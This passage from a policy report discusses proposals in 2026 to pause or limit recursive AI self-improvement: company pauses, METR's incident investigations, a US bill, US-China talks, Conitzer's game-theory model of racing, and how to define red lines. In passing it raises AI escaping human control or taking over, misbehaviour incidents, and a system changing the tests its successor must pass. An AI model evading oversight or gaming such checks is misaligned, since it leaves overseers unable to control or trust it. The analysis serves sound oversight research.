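Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes the obvious suspicion that any market leader would like its rivals to stop trying to catch up, but says Anthropic's leaders seem sincere. Even if they are, a pause that binds everybody equally preserves the leader's advantage, so its rivals would need some other reason to agree.

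Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three more models, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had promised to slow down only if others did, so it did not break its promise, but Vinge would have predicted this result.

OpenAI is a partial counterexample. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of the models it was preparing to release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It said the pause had caused significant costs and delays. But the pause did not keep the company out of the market for long. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested a version of the Astra model that OpenAI had described in August as upcoming.

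Calls to limit self-improvement grew much stronger in September. Amodei wrote in his post that AI's growing ability to develop its own successors had been speeding up progress since about the summer, and that people might lose the ability to understand and control the results. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan describe an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies. The signatories ask the government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Like Anthropic in its June proposal, they ask for the ability to slow down, not an immediate halt.

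On 28 September, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a paper warning of an intelligence explosion. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that in one of the paper's scenarios, a year's progress takes weeks. The group estimated that once AI reached expert level in research, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They said an explosion was far from certain, since shortages of computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. They recommended that governments have ways to see how far AI research has been automated and to pause it, along with compulsory incident reporting and independent evaluators.

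Some critics object more to the proposed limits than to the concern about self-improvement. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee expressing personal views, would support laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. But it expresses concern that broad limits would treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, although developers have done this for years, and would hold back medicine and economic growth. Jonathan Zittrain, a law and computer science professor at Harvard, is wary of firm predictions. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), he calls anyone who thinks they have a timetable "deluded or selling something", though he adds that some of the boldest forecasts from 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

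Fist and Khan recommend preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. This answers part of the critics' case, because building the means to verify a pause doesn't commit anyone to using them. By early December, the companies had apparently not agreed on a joint pause or a way to verify one.

Outside evaluators have made more progress. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent investigators with deep access, who could trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether a company's planned fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months. Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to staff who may share confidential information. METR's home page listed no report on those incidents on 5 December,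 which may mean only that the work is taking longer. The agreement is voluntary, so it doesn't settle what happens when a company doesn't want outside investigators.

### Bills and talks between governments

Laws could bind companies that won't accept limits voluntarily. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. A list of precursors has to include abilities that appear before superintelligence, so it may well include some that ordinary products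 already have.

The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Newsweek, December 2026).

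An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Vinge objected that a ban merely ensures that someone else develops the technology first. The two governments have at least begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents after a summit in September. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account included a statement that AI should always remain under human control.

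Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America notes that no written statement from the talks included this (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). A country could follow such a rule on weapons while its laboratories let AI design its own successors. The talks could make a later agreement easier, but they have not yet produced a limit on self-improvement.

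### When to start if a rival might

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to examine what two competitors should do. Each must decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does it. It also causes expected damage of r to each party, where r measures the risk relative to the benefit (it is not the returns exponent in the growth equation). If the risks add up, one party's results are:

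| | Rival starts | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Party starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Party refrains | −r | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, starting changes the party's own result by 1 − r. It should therefore start if r is less than 1 and refrain if r is more than 1. Conitzer works through three values:

- At r = 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2, so competition does no harm.
- At r = 3/4, both start and each loses 1/2, although both would have preferred that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.
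- At r = 3/2, starting alone loses 1/2, so each should refrain even if the rival goes ahead.

Vinge's claim fits the middle case. The last case is simpler than most participants in the debate suggest, because a party that believed the danger was that great would stop without a treaty.

The picture changes if the risks don't add up. Perhaps every such process ends in disaster or none does, and people don't know which. A second process then adds no danger:

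| | Rival starts | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Party starts | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Party refrains | −r | 0 |

Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the materials are as bad as they fear, a candle in either flat would burn down the whole house. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but if one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. At r = 3/2, it is stable for both to start and also for both to refrain, although each loses 1/2 if both start and nothing if both refrain. He suspects that habit could lead people to the worse result, just as neighbours who have always lit small candles might carry on when the shop has only very large ones.

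What a party should do now depends on how likely its rival is to start. If that probability is p, the expected gain from starting is p + (1 − p) × (1 − r). At r = 3/2, this is positive whenever p is above 1/3. At r = 10, p would have to be above 9/10. The greater the danger, the higher p must be for starting to make sense.

The two versions of the game call for different remedies. In the flammable house, each party would only need to see that the other had refrained, and Anthropic's proposed verification system would make that possible. In the prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4, a party that knows its rival has refrained still gains 1/4 by starting, so verification would have to come with a penalty larger than 1/4.

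The game leaves out disagreement about r, which could make matters worse. Suppose one government thinks r is 1/4 and the other thinks it is 3/2. The optimistic government will start in either version. The worried one does best by starting too if a second program adds no risk, since the danger exists anyway, but it should still refrain if a second program does add risk. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. A government that sees self-improvement as protection against a rival's domination would also count that protection as a benefit, which lowers r and makes starting more attractive.

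The numbers illustrate how the choice is structured and are not estimates of the real danger. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to say self-improvement would be safe.

### Telling routine automation from recursive self-improvement

In the game, starting is a single act. Conitzer points out that real development may have no single starting point unless people create one by defining a red line.

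Conitzer found out how hard this is in October, at an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. His working group had to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person could not imagine a reasonable list and withdrew. The others proposed conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Better computer security would help against a much stronger version of today's AI, but would do little against an AI whose reasoning people could not follow at all.

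They also had trouble deciding what counted as recursive self-improvement. If the definition includes AI speeding up research while people still do some of the steps, it has already begun. If the definition requires that no people be involved, a company could avoid it by having someone approve each step. Conitzer doubts that such approval would always be meaningful. A judge who sees that a computer has labelled a defendant "high-risk" may hesitate to disagree, and it would be harder still to overrule a superhuman system's opinion of an even more capable system.

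According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should be. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute, Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Rules based on configurations are promising because an inspector can check what a company allows its systems to do. Two companies might use the same model, with one requiring a person to approve every training run and the other letting the model start its own. A rule could also forbid a system from changing the tests its successor must pass.

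ITmedia describes three stages that some people use to classify AI's role in AI development. AI first assists researchers, then runs a whole cycle of experiments on a problem that people have chosen, and finally decides what to work on and builds the next system. Limits that started at the first stage would cover nearly every AI developer. Limits that started at the third might come too late, because a company that had already automated its experiments could remove the remaining human approvals in an afternoon. Starting at the second stage would leave more time, but it would also restrict useful safety research, such as the Claude agents' experiments on supervising a stronger model.

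Regulators would need information to apply any of these thresholds. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. But it also found no systematic reporting on how much research the leading laboratories have automated, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

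Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic, in an amended filing before its share sale, said it might imminently reach its own threshold, roughly a doubling of the rate of progress because of AI. Whether it has reached that threshold depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. If AI caused less than half, as Tadepalli argues, the figure would be below 1.5.
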